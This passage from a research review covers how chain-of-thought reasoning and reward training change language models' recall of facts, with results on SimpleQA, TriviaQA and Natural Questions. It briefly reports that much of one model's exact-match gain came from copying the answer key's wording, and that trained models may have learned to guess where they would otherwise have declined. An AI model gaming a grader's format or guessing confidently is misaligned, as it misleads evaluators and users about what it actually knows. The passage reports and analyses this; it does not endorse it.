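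The researchers tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. To test this, they replaced each chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on questions of the four kinds used in *Inside-Out*. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

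The other explanation is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the correct one. To test this more widely, the researchers extracted the facts from each chain of thought and removed any that restated the question or revealed an answer. They then gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. These facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k from reasoning and worked much better than filler of similar length. Full reasoning also did better than filler alone, so both explanations seem to be right.

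The model writes these related facts itself, so they may be false. The researchers had the same model check each fact separately, with web search. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the other set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The difference was smaller but remained among chains of thought for the same question. Keeping only chains that stated facts, all of them correct, would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA, and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other set. But this selection relied on web searches, which could have answered many of the questions directly.

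### Rewarding correct trivia answers

If models recall facts better with reasoning, training might improve that reasoning further. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. They used a method similar to GRPO, with eight rollouts per question. An exact match with the reference answer earned 1 point, an answer that only contained it earned 0.5, and the wrong format incurred a small penalty. They did not reward the chain of thought itself.

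They scored the results in two ways. Exact match requires the same wording as a stored answer. For the looser measure, which they call *Ex-Recall*, a second model picks out a single answer from the response, and the response counts as correct if that answer contains a stored one. For comparison, they also trained the original model to imitate its own chains of thought that had led to correct answers:

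| Test | Exact match, before | Exact match, after reward | Ex-Recall, before | Ex-Recall, after reward | Ex-Recall, after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% | 63.8% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% | 31.5% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 27.6% | 26.0% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.0% |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points and Ex-Recall by only 9.9. The other 17 points, nearly two thirds of the rise, came from matching the answer key's wording. The reward encouraged this directly, because it was twice as large for an exact match.

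The 9.9-point gain is better evidence of improved recall. Smaller gains carried over to Natural Questions, which come from real web searches, and to HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.5%. The rise in Ex-Recall on SimpleQA was too small to distinguish from chance.

Imitating correct chains of thought helped much less than reward training, raising Ex-Recall on TriviaQA by 3.7 points. Imitation learns only from the original model's successes, while reward training also learns from failures and keeps sampling from the model as it improves. The comparison is not perfectly even, because reward training sampled about eight times as many rollouts as there were chains of thought to imitate.

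The reasoning did not become noticeably better, although it grew slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107 on TriviaQA. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model switched between several names and settled on a wrong one, while the trained model went straight to the correct answer, Rudyard Kipling. Ma and Hewitt note that the trained model sometimes seemed to just guess more accurately after a little reasoning.

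Reward training also works when the model writes no reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models with GRPO to give short answers directly, and removed every test question about a fact that appeared in training. A language model judged the answers by meaning. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen. Training the models to imitate their own correct answers again helped less, and taking the most common of 32 answers from each model before reward training gave only a small gain.

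The training facts could not have taught the models the answers to the test questions. The models may have learned what kind of answer a benchmark expects, or learned to guess when they would otherwise have declined, since a wrong answer is penalized no more than declining. However, training on one set of questions also raised scores on others, except where SimpleQA was involved, so habits specific to one benchmark can't explain the whole gain.

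### Answers that repeated sampling never reaches

Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. They then took the questions that greedy decoding had answered wrongly before training and counted how many the trained model got right. It corrected about 52% of those where 9 to 16 of the 128 answers had been correct. It corrected between 6% and 13% of those where none had been correct, although training had never rewarded an answer to any of these questions.

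The models may have been able to produce many of these answers, but only rarely. A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. With 256 attempts, the untrained models came close to the coverage of the trained ones. Most of the gain therefore came from raising the probability of answers that the untrained models would eventually have produced with more attempts.

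Questions with no correct answer in 128 attempts were also the most useful for training. The researchers trained separate models on equally large sets of easy questions, intermediate questions and these apparently unsolvable ones. The last set alone produced about 83% of the gain from the full training data, compared with 70% for the intermediate set and 31% for the easy set. Rewards on the apparently unsolvable questions began near zero and rose steadily as training reinforced the rare correct answers.

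This stops working when successes are too rare. None of the training methods that Yang and colleagues tried gave a meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, where the models began with 4% to 5% of answers correct. Models of this size may never have stored many of those facts, or may produce them too rarely for the training to reward. A low score doesn't show which explanation is right, but the remedies differ. The model has to learn a missing fact from more training text or look it up, whereas reasoning or practice on other facts may bring out a fact it has stored.

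Sampling more answers to the same prompt is a poor way to find out whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it, because a model that fails every time may still answer correctly with reasoning switched on or after a one-letter hint. A probe can also indicate that a model has stored a fact, but only if someone supplies the correct answer for the probe to score. The result does not show that any practical method would make the model write that answer.

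The results for facts also affect how to interpret pass@k in mathematics. *Thinking to Recall* found higher coverage at 100 attempts with reasoning switched on, though the model can't have gained any facts because its weights had not changed. Likewise, if a trained model solves mathematics problems that its base model missed in hundreds of attempts, this alone does not show that training created the ability. The comparison is limited because a model can build a new proof from skills it already has, but it can't use those skills to work out an arbitrary fact, such as the name of a stranger's spouse.
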